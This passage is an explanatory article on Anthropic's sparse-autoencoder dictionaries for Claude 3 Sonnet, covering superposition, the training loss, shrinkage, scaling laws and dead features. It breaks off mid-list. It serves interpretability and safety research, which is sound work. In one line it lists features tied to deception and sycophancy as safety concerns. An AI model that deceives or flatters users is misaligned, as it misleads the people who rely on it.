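# Scaling Monosemanticity: Anthropic's sparse dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

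## What the project was and the ideas it rests on

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. On 21 May 2024, while the model was still in public use, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reported an attempt to read the model's internal state. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on numbers recorded from the middle of the model. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer neural network that learns to rebuild another network's internal state from a small number of "features". The full set of features it learns is its "dictionary". The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features (hereafter 1M, 4M and 34M). Many of the features had a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, bugs in code or flattery.

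Templeton and colleagues studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a "base" model, and then finetune it to behave as an assistant. Templeton and colleagues used the finetuned model, but noted that the method also worked on the base model.

The research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Anthropic is interested in it mostly for safety reasons. If nobody knows why a model gives a particular answer, it is hard to be confident that the next answer will be truthful or harmless.

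### What there is to read inside a model

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors it receives and adds it back to them, so the next layer receives a running sum. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every token that could come next.

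Training fixes the model's weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are the values the model computes for each token as it processes a text, and the residual stream consists of activations. The autoencoders learned from activations alone.

Researchers can easily access these numbers. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a post for general readers, points out, they can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. (A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a value.) But most neurons have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image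 classifier, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and call a unit with one meaning monosemantic, hence the titles of Anthropic's papers.

There is also no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors that applies equally here. If you apply a random invertible transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now holds something different.

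Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each had a single meaning, but gave up because training on next-token prediction pushes towards polysemantic neurons, even in a network where only one neuron fires at a time. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and must predict a different next token in each of four equally common situations, A to D. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

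### Concepts as directions

If the meaningful unit is neither a neuron nor a coordinate, the obvious candidate is a direction in the space of activations, which can run across many neurons. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims: that activations decompose into features that can be understood independently, and that each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is

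x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Features can be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be a weighted sum. One reason to expect networks to work this way is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction.

Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which needs two dimensions and so can't be represented by a single direction.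 The weak form is well supported, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello could tell white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

Lee and colleagues note in their survey that the mathematical proofs that language models represent concepts linearly cover only the final layer, but Anthropic's dictionaries describe a middle one. They also list the Sonnet work both as evidence that concepts are represented linearly and as research that assumes this to justify its tools. Both descriptions seem fair, so the results need careful interpretation. A sparse autoencoder returns a set of directions whatever data it receives, so finding directions in Sonnet is weak evidence.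 Stronger evidence could come from showing that the directions have consistent meanings and that changing them changes the model's output as those meanings predict.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more than n concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this by using directions that are *almost* at right angles, the number of which can grow exponentially with n.

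Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had only two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

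The pentagon also shows what the trick costs. Call the five concepts A to E, in order round the pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read how strongly a concept is present, project the stored point onto that concept's direction:

| Concept | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
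| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, its neighbours B and E read 0.31 even though both are absent. A network can remove this interference by treating readings below some threshold as zero. But when A and C are both present, the scheme fails because B, which is absent, has the highest reading. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so such collisions are rare. Most concepts in text seem to be sparse; few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example.

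Real models have far more than two dimensions, so collisions there are milder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows theoretically that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must recover each one. This result leaves open whether trained language models use that capacity, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

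### Dictionary learning

If the hypotheses hold, a researcher who records activations sees only the sums, and knows neither the directions nor which of them were active on a given token. Recovering both is usually called dictionary learning. In the pentagon case, the data would be points in the plane, and most would lie along five spokes because usually no more than one concept is present. An algorithm that searches for a few directions from which it can rebuild every point, using as few as possible each time, would find the spokes without any information about their meaning. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it fires.

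When Anthropic announced the Sonnet work, it said that neurons combine into features and features into internal states, just as letters combine into words and words into sentences.

Recovering a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter list of activations would be hopeless without sparsity. Even with sparsity, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently at scale. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before settling on the sparse autoencoder, which gives only an approximate solution. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets. It is also structured much like one of the model's own layers, so it is less likely than a stronger algorithm to find features that the model itself cannot access. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalises the use of many features at once.

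### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its first full demonstration on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded neuron activations from a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No neuron behaved similarly. Adam Jermyn also scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a guess. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy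 of the model with its weights shuffled. Apart from features for single tokens, that dictionary made little sense, which suggests that the original reflected something the model had learned as well as patterns in the text.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core result on another one-layer model and found many interpretable features. But more than half of the features in his dictionary almost never fired, and nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

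Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had been working in parallel, building on earlier reports by Lee Sharkey and others. They used two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mainly studied the residual stream, as the Sonnet project later would. The stream is 512 dimensions wide in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 features for Pythia-70M. A training run on 5 to 50 million activations took under an hour on one graphics processor. The features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the directions that older statistical methods found, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. The rebuilt activations also lost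 information. Substituting them for the real ones in layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

In late 2023, there was decent evidence that the method worked on very small models, but several reasons to doubt that it would work on larger ones. The most obvious was cost. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for a single layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would require an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that the autoencoder might need a substantial share of the model's original training text to learn them, and training it could cost more than training the model itself. Nobody knew how dictionary size or training data should grow with the model. The original results also came from a one-layer model, where features act almost directly on the output. The team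 acknowledged that this favours the linear picture and made their results less likely to generalise.

The Sonnet project was the test. Its largest dictionary had 256 times as many features as the largest of 2023, and Hoagy Cunningham was by then among the authors. Templeton and colleagues list six key results, which in plain words are:

1. Sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features in large models too.
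2. Scaling laws, the regular relations between computing budget and training loss, can guide the choice of dictionary size and training length.
3. The features are highly abstract. A single one can respond to the same concept in several languages, in images as well as text, and in concrete cases as well as general discussion.
4. The rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary needed to give it a feature of its own, and the relation looks systematic.
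5. Changing a feature's strength steers the model: with the bridge feature turned up, Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.
6. Some features relate to safety concerns, among them deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and dangerous content.

The 2024 publication was a web page without an abstract. In May 2026 the paper also appeared on the preprint server arXiv, with an abstract that presents the work as answering whether dictionary learning scales beyond small transformers. The abstract also names two "significant limitations". First, the set of features is incomplete, so the model may represent a concept even if no feature for it was found. Second, Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. This is a stricter requirement than a feature's label fitting the text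 on which it fires.

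## Training a dictionary on one layer of the model

Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on activations recorded at a single point in Claude 3 Sonnet, the residual stream halfway through the model's layers.

### Why the middle of the residual stream

One reason for using the residual stream was that it takes less compute than using the neurons inside a layer, which Bricken and colleagues had recorded. A layer of Sonnet has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and an autoencoder needs two weights per feature for every dimension of its input, one for reading the input and one for rebuilding it. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Sonnet's stream, which the paper calls D. If D were 4,096, the 34M dictionary would have about 275 billion weights. It would have more than a trillion if it were trained on the neurons instead and each layer had four times as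 many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a common ratio in transformers.

The team also expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features, since early layers mostly deal with individual tokens and late layers with choosing the next token. But for some prompts, the most important features found there described only the input or the output, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that Sonnet had done the relevant computation before or after the middle layer.

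Training on the residual stream also reduces a problem that the team calls cross-layer superposition. Training optimizes only the model's final prediction, so it makes little difference whether layer 17 or layer 18 computes a feature, or whether each computes part of it. The team therefore believes that large models spread many features across several layers. An autoencoder trained on the neurons of layer 17 would capture only part of such a feature. The residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, so it combines the parts computed up to that point.

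That only partly solves the problem. If four layers contribute equally to a feature and two of them come after the midpoint, where the team recorded the residual stream, the recording contains only half of the feature. Researchers who look at the texts that activate that half may then misinterpret the feature. Templeton and colleagues considered this a fundamental difficulty and did not know how to solve it.

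### From text to activations

The team ran Sonnet on text resembling parts of its pretraining data and recorded the residual stream. The text contained no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses for finetuning, so the dictionaries were trained on different material from the chats Sonnet handled every day. Templeton and colleagues call this a superficial limitation. They took it as a good sign that the features also fire on relevant pictures, and some fire reliably on chats. Still, a concept that occurs only in chats may have no feature, because the autoencoder had no examples to learn it from.

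Next, the team shuffled the activations. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, and shuffling gives each training batch a mix of subjects. The team trained the autoencoder on each activation only once.

The team then multiplied all the activations by a single constant so that their mean squared length equalled D. Without this step, the same penalty on active features would have a weaker effect in a model with larger activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), an informal post that describes the training procedure in more detail, gives the target as a mean length of √D. The two targets agree exactly only if all the activations have the same length.

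### Encoding, decoding and the loss

For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the strength of feature i as

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of D learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a learned constant vector.

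The pentagon from the previous section shows what the bias is for. When only concept A is present, its neighbours B and E read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 on every feature lowers the readings of B and E to zero and reduces A from 1.00 to 0.69. A decoder vector of length 1.45 brings A back to 1.00.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

where the double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector and λ = 5. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an "L1 penalty", which grows with the total strength of the active features. What researchers really want to keep low is the *number* of active features. But that number changes in jumps, so it has no slope for the training algorithm to follow, and the total strength serves as a substitute.

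The penalty includes the decoder norms because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it without making the features any sparser. Halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would halve the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged, and repeating this would shrink the penalty to almost nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. For Sonnet, the team left the lengths free and penalised the product fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which this rescaling does not change. The paper defines a feature's activation as this product. Anthropic called the new penalty the most important change since 2023. With the old setup, large dictionaries often had a higher loss or contained many nearly identical features, while the new one reached single-digit millions of features without these problems.

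The same post gives the usual settings. The decoder vectors start in random directions, and the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The penalty coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. A typical run takes 200,000 steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations each, for a total of up to about 800 million. Anthropic chose these settings to lower the loss, though the team acknowledges in the post that the loss is not what it ultimately cares about.

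### Why the penalty makes features too weak

Suppose that only one feature is present, with true strength a, and that the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, with a decoder vector of length 1. If the encoder outputs strength f, the loss is

(a − f)² + 5f

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + 5, which is zero at f = a − 2.5. If a is below 2.5, that value is negative, which ReLU rules out, so the best available choice is f = 0. The autoencoder therefore drops every feature weaker than 2.5 and underestimates the rest by 2.5, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In general the shortfall is λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature of strength 1 that comes out as ½ when λ = 1. A longer decoder vector can't correct this, because the penalty applies to the product of the feature's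 strength and the vector's length.

The calculation assumes a single active feature, a perfect direction and an encoder that outputs the best f for each input. When several overlapping features are active, one can make up for some of the strength another has lost, so the shortfalls vary.

How much 2.5 matters depends on D. If D were 4,096, a typical activation vector would have length 64, and a feature at the cut-off would have only 4% of that length. But if 100 features at right angles to one another were each 2.5 too weak, their combined squared error would be 625, or 15% of the average squared length.

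Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders, however much computing power they used. They tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as a feature gets stronger. This improved the numerical quality measures but made the features less interpretable, and the team did not know why. The result is a good reason not to treat lower reconstruction error as proof of a better dictionary.

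### How much the dictionaries captured

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which in the 34M dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, meaning that the squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the autoencoder always returned the average activation.

These limits cover all three dictionaries, so they don't show how much the 34M dictionary improved on the 1M one. Some readers also thought 300 active features was high. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, recalled a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, replied that the true number might simply be very high.

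The April post has comparable figures for the residual stream of a transformer with four layers, using dictionaries of 131,072 features:

| λ | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

With a heavier penalty, the dictionary uses fewer features but reconstructs activations less accurately, and there is no principled way to choose the best balance. Anthropic picked the coefficient whose features seemed most useful for interpretation. At λ = 5, the value also used for Sonnet, the small model's dictionary used 33 features and had an error of 0.16. The upper limits for Sonnet are 300 features and an error of 0.35, so its results could be much worse on both measures, which would be unsurprising for a far larger model.

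The last column of the table is the most informative, because it measures whether the language model still works. Researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions, let the model continue, and record how well it predicts the next token. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it, the loss recovered is

1 − (loss with reconstructions − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after researchers replace the activations with zeros. This can make a poor result look good, because wiping out the residual stream does enormous damage. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0 and its loss with zeros is 12.0. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.5 scores 95%, yet it increases the model's perplexity by 65%. That is slightly worse than the damage Cunningham and colleagues measured in Pythia-70M.

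Templeton and colleagues report no such figure for Sonnet, either as loss recovered or as the loss itself. This is a serious gap because the 65% measures only how closely the reconstructions match the activations, and a small error in an important direction can harm the model's predictions more than a large error elsewhere. The later steering experiments don't fill the gap, since the team changed one feature in the reconstruction and then added the reconstruction error back, so the activations still contained whatever the dictionary had missed.

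### What the missing third may contain

Some of the unexplained variance must come from shrinkage and some from concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned. If these were the only causes, better training and larger dictionaries would eventually remove it.

Evidence from other models counts against this. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of existing dictionaries for three openly available models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded about 247,000 activations and tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary, which it could not have done if the errors were random noise. There are therefore whole groups of directions that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn.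 Larger dictionaries also do badly on the tokens that small ones rebuild badly.

Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that a linear map can predict (linear error) from the rest (nonlinear error). In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, with the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. This suggests that the linear part contains features a larger dictionary would find, while the nonlinear part contains something else.

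Two further experiments weakly support this reading. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The autoencoder for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries they tested, both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

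If Sonnet is similar, some of the missing variance would remain however large the dictionary. Whether it is similar is very uncertain, because nobody outside Anthropic can run the test on Sonnet, and the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues used had newer designs that produce less shrinkage. Even in the Gemma models, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size in the layers outside the middle.

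Researchers also disagree about how much damage reconstruction errors do relative to their size. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised a model's prediction loss more than random changes of equal size. In follow-up studies, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Purely random directions may have been too weak a comparison, since changes along many of them probably have little effect on a model.

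### Later designs and Anthropic's own changes

The most direct remedy for shrinkage is to correct the feature strengths after training. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, proposed training the decoder further to do this. But by then the penalty has also influenced which directions the autoencoder learned, and rescaling the features does not change those directions.

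Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead changed the encoder. They observed that an encoder both detects which features are present and estimates their strength, but only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated autoencoder separates the two calculations, which share most of their weights, and penalises only detection. This removed the systematic underestimation. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, it often needed only half as many active features to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Each training step takes up to 50% more computation, so for a fair comparison they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more features.

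They also tested how much of the gain came from fixing shrinkage. In a one-layer model, they froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and corrected only its estimates of strength, which closed only a small part of the gap. The L1 penalty had apparently led to worse directions as well as weaker features, and Sonnet's dictionaries may have the same flaw because they used the same kind of penalty. Human raters, who did not know which design a feature came from, found gated features at least comparable to ordinary ones in interpretability, but the study was too small to show that they were easier to interpret.

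Two other designs are simpler. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets readings below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

The earlier example shows why this helps. If a feature of strength a costs a flat amount λ to use, the autoencoder can either drop it, for an error of a², or keep it at full strength, for a cost of λ. It should keep the feature whenever a is greater than √λ. With λ = 6.25 the cut-off is again 2.5, but the features above it keep their strength:

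| True strength | L1 penalty, λ = 5 | Penalty on the count, λ = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

In practice, some shrinkage remains. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the original activations.

Anthropic moved away from the Sonnet design fairly soon. In its own tests, gated and TopK autoencoders both gave a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and error than the L1 penalty, and performed about as well as each other. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described its new training techniques, this time for JumpReLU autoencoders. According to a later LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most researchers ignored the description at first because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification.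 The post recommends the method, and SAELens, a public library for training sparse autoencoders, now supports it.

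## Choosing dictionary size and training length, and the features that never fire

A larger dictionary has room for more features, and longer training improves the ones it has, but both take more compute. Every activation passes through the weights of every feature, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. Total compute is therefore proportional to the number of features times the number of steps. On a fixed compute budget, the Sonnet team could train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer, and it needed a way to choose before starting the largest run.

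### Scaling laws

Templeton and colleagues used a method that AI companies already apply to language models. They trained dictionaries with many combinations of size and length, kept the other settings fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each computing budget. The loss was the one described in the previous section, with λ = 5. They found that:

- With the best combination at each budget, the loss falls approximately as a power law. Multiplying the budget by a given factor always cuts the loss by about the same proportion.
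- The best number of features and the best number of steps also grow as power laws. Features grow somewhat faster, though the team warned that this could change at larger budgets.
- The best learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, falls as a power law. The team extrapolated this trend to the larger runs, tried a narrow range of learning rates that it suggested, and kept the one with the lowest loss.

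An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the loss is

30 / F^0.4 + 23 / S^0.6

where F is the number of features in millions and S is the number of steps in hundreds of thousands. The first term is the loss from having too few features and the second is the loss from training too briefly. The table compares two budgets, the second 32 times as large as the first:

| Small budget: features, steps | Loss | Large budget: features, steps | Loss |
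|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5M, 800,000 | 46.2 | 4M, 3,200,000 | 20.1 |
| 1M, 400,000 | 40.0 | 8M, 1,600,000 | 17.4 |
| 2M, 200,000 | **37.9** | 16M, 800,000 | **16.5** |
| 4M, 100,000 | 40.2 | 32M, 400,000 | 17.5 |
| 8M, 50,000 | 47.9 | 64M, 200,000 | 20.9 |

The best choice moves from 2 million features and 200,000 steps to 16 million features and 800,000 steps. So a 32-fold increase in compute should go toward training eight times as many features for four times as many steps. Researchers who found this pattern in small runs could predict that another 32-fold increase would call for 128 million features and 3.2 million steps.

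Templeton and colleagues say they used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary. They don't say they used it to choose the size, or the training length of the two smaller dictionaries. All three sizes are powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵), so they were probably chosen as round numbers rather than as the exact optimum for some budget.

A few weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported similar work at OpenAI. The team trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models built like GPT-4, as well as one with 16 million features on GPT-4 itself. The reconstruction error again followed a power law in compute. With 32 active features per token, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

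But Gao and colleagues called this way of choosing a training length "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to aim for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Researchers train a dictionary for its features and have little use for its reconstructions. A larger dictionary also has a wider choice of features for reconstructing each input, so its error can be lower even if its features are no better.

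Gao and colleagues therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as the 0.65th power of the number of features, so doubling the features takes about 1.6 times the tokens and 3.1 times the compute. They thought the ideal was somewhere between the two approaches, and they didn't have enough compute to train their largest dictionary to convergence. The 34M Sonnet dictionary probably wasn't trained to convergence either, since the team chose its training length to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute.

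### How many features were alive

At the end of training, Templeton and colleagues ran each dictionary on a sample of 10 million tokens and counted as dead every feature that never fired. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Living features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

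The 34M dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one but only about 4.3 times as many living ones. That is 29.4 million more features, but only about 9 million more living ones. From 1M to 4M and from 4M to 34M, the number of living features grew roughly as the 0.7th power of dictionary size. At that rate, doubling the number of living features would take a dictionary about 2.7 times as large, though the trend is rough because it is based on three rounded percentages.

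Dead features waste compute, because the encoder computes an activation for every feature on every token. They may also have distorted the scaling analysis, which counted dead features along with live ones. A training method that left fewer features dead could have had a different optimal dictionary size.

Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. A feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that many features counted as dead did fire occasionally, but far less often than the cut-off required. It attributed this to the autoencoders apparently settling into poor solutions, rather than to rarity. Nobody has published how many of Sonnet's dead features are rare and how many are useless.

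### Why features die

Training can't update a feature that never fires. ReLU sets the feature's output to zero, so a small change to its weights changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, and the gradient for those weights is zero.

Most explanations of why some features never fire start with the sparsity penalty. In February 2024, Anthropic suggested that the penalty eliminates features before they find a useful direction. The loss from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose the rest of the dictionary leaves an error vector r on some token, and a feature has a decoder vector d of length 1. Using the feature at a small strength f changes the squared error by about −2f(r · d) and adds 5f to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if r · d is greater than 2.5.

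At the start of training, the feature's direction d is random. Given how the team scaled the activations, the overlap between an activation and a random direction is typically about 1, so on most tokens the feature raises the loss and training weakens it. By the time the other features explain 65% of the variance, the typical overlap has fallen to about 0.6. A feature whose direction isn't useful by then is unlikely to become useful. This is presumably why it helps to raise the penalty gradually from zero.

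The same post offers an explanation for the rarely firing features in Neel Nanda's replication. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar cluster of rarely firing features in their very wide dictionaries. Nearly all of Nanda's features detected the same direction, but their decoder vectors looked random. According to Anthropic, the shared direction consists of neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The 2023 encoder subtracted a learned constant from its input, so the input from each of these neurons was nearly fixed, and putting weight on them worked like lowering the feature's bias. Training had reduced the features' firing in every available way, and because the features never learned a useful direction, their decoder vectors stayed random.

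Some features are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a model in which one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If a feature's random starting weight on that coordinate is +0.01, the coordinate always adds about 10 to the feature's pre-activation and the feature fires on everything, whereas a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10 and the feature never fires.

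They measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. If the starting weights are random and the biases are zero, the share of features that ReLU silences on all of 100,000 test tokens is

Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it can't exceed 50%. TopK autoencoders can lose more, because the same few features win a place among the k strongest on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that ReLU silenced at the start and 0.89 with the corresponding share for TopK. Subtracting the average activation from the data first cut deaths at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

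Outliers probably explain few of the dead features in the Sonnet dictionaries. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries with no dead features for every language model they tried. Their formula for ReLU also doesn't depend on dictionary size, and all three Sonnet dictionaries used the same kind of activations, so outliers should have silenced about the same share of features in each. Only 2% of features in the 1M dictionary were dead. That dictionary is unlikely to have started with many more and revived them, because subtracting a learned constant from the input is the main way such features recover in other designs, and the Sonnet encoder had no such constant.

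The starting weights are a better candidate, because their effect does grow with dictionary size. In its April 2024 post, Anthropic noted that the reconstruction error at the start of training rose with the number of features, and warned that this might cause problems in large enough dictionaries. At the start, each feature fires on about half of all activations and adds a small vector in its own direction to the reconstruction. If the stream had 4,096 dimensions and every decoder vector had length 0.1, a value the post calls reasonable, the first reconstruction would be about 1.3 times as long as the real activation in the 1M dictionary, 5 times in the 4M one and 41 times in the 34M one. Training would then begin by sharply reducing the activations of nearly every feature, which could permanently stop many of them from firing.

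That calculation is only suggestive, because Anthropic varied the starting length with dictionary size and hasn't published the values for Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues also don't say why their features died.

### Keeping features alive

Bricken and colleagues used "resampling" in 2023. Periodically during training, they looked for features that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. This let a dictionary of a given size represent more features, but it did not scale well. By January 2024, Anthropic had reported that very large autoencoders could easily have more than 50% dead features even with resampling.

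The same post introduced a replacement called ghost grads. This method runs the autoencoder a second time with only the dead features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and whose slope is never zero. It trains the dead features to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. Few features stayed dead, and often none did, but training took roughly twice the compute. A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost grads had been a big improvement for one-layer models but had made little difference in first tests on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the loss worse.

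By April, Anthropic had dropped both methods. With its new training setup, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, by the same 10-million-token standard. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported that 35% of features were dead in a dictionary of 4 million. The April post doesn't specify which runs the 1% covers, so the two figures may not conflict, but the low rate didn't carry over to Sonnet.

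OpenAI did better. In a dictionary of 2 million features for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they took no countermeasures. Two changes removed most of these. One was to start the encoder parallel to the decoder, as Anthropic also did. The other was an extra loss term called AuxK, which works as follows:

1. Flag every feature that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.
2. For each activation, take the flagged features with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and use them to predict the error that the main reconstruction left.
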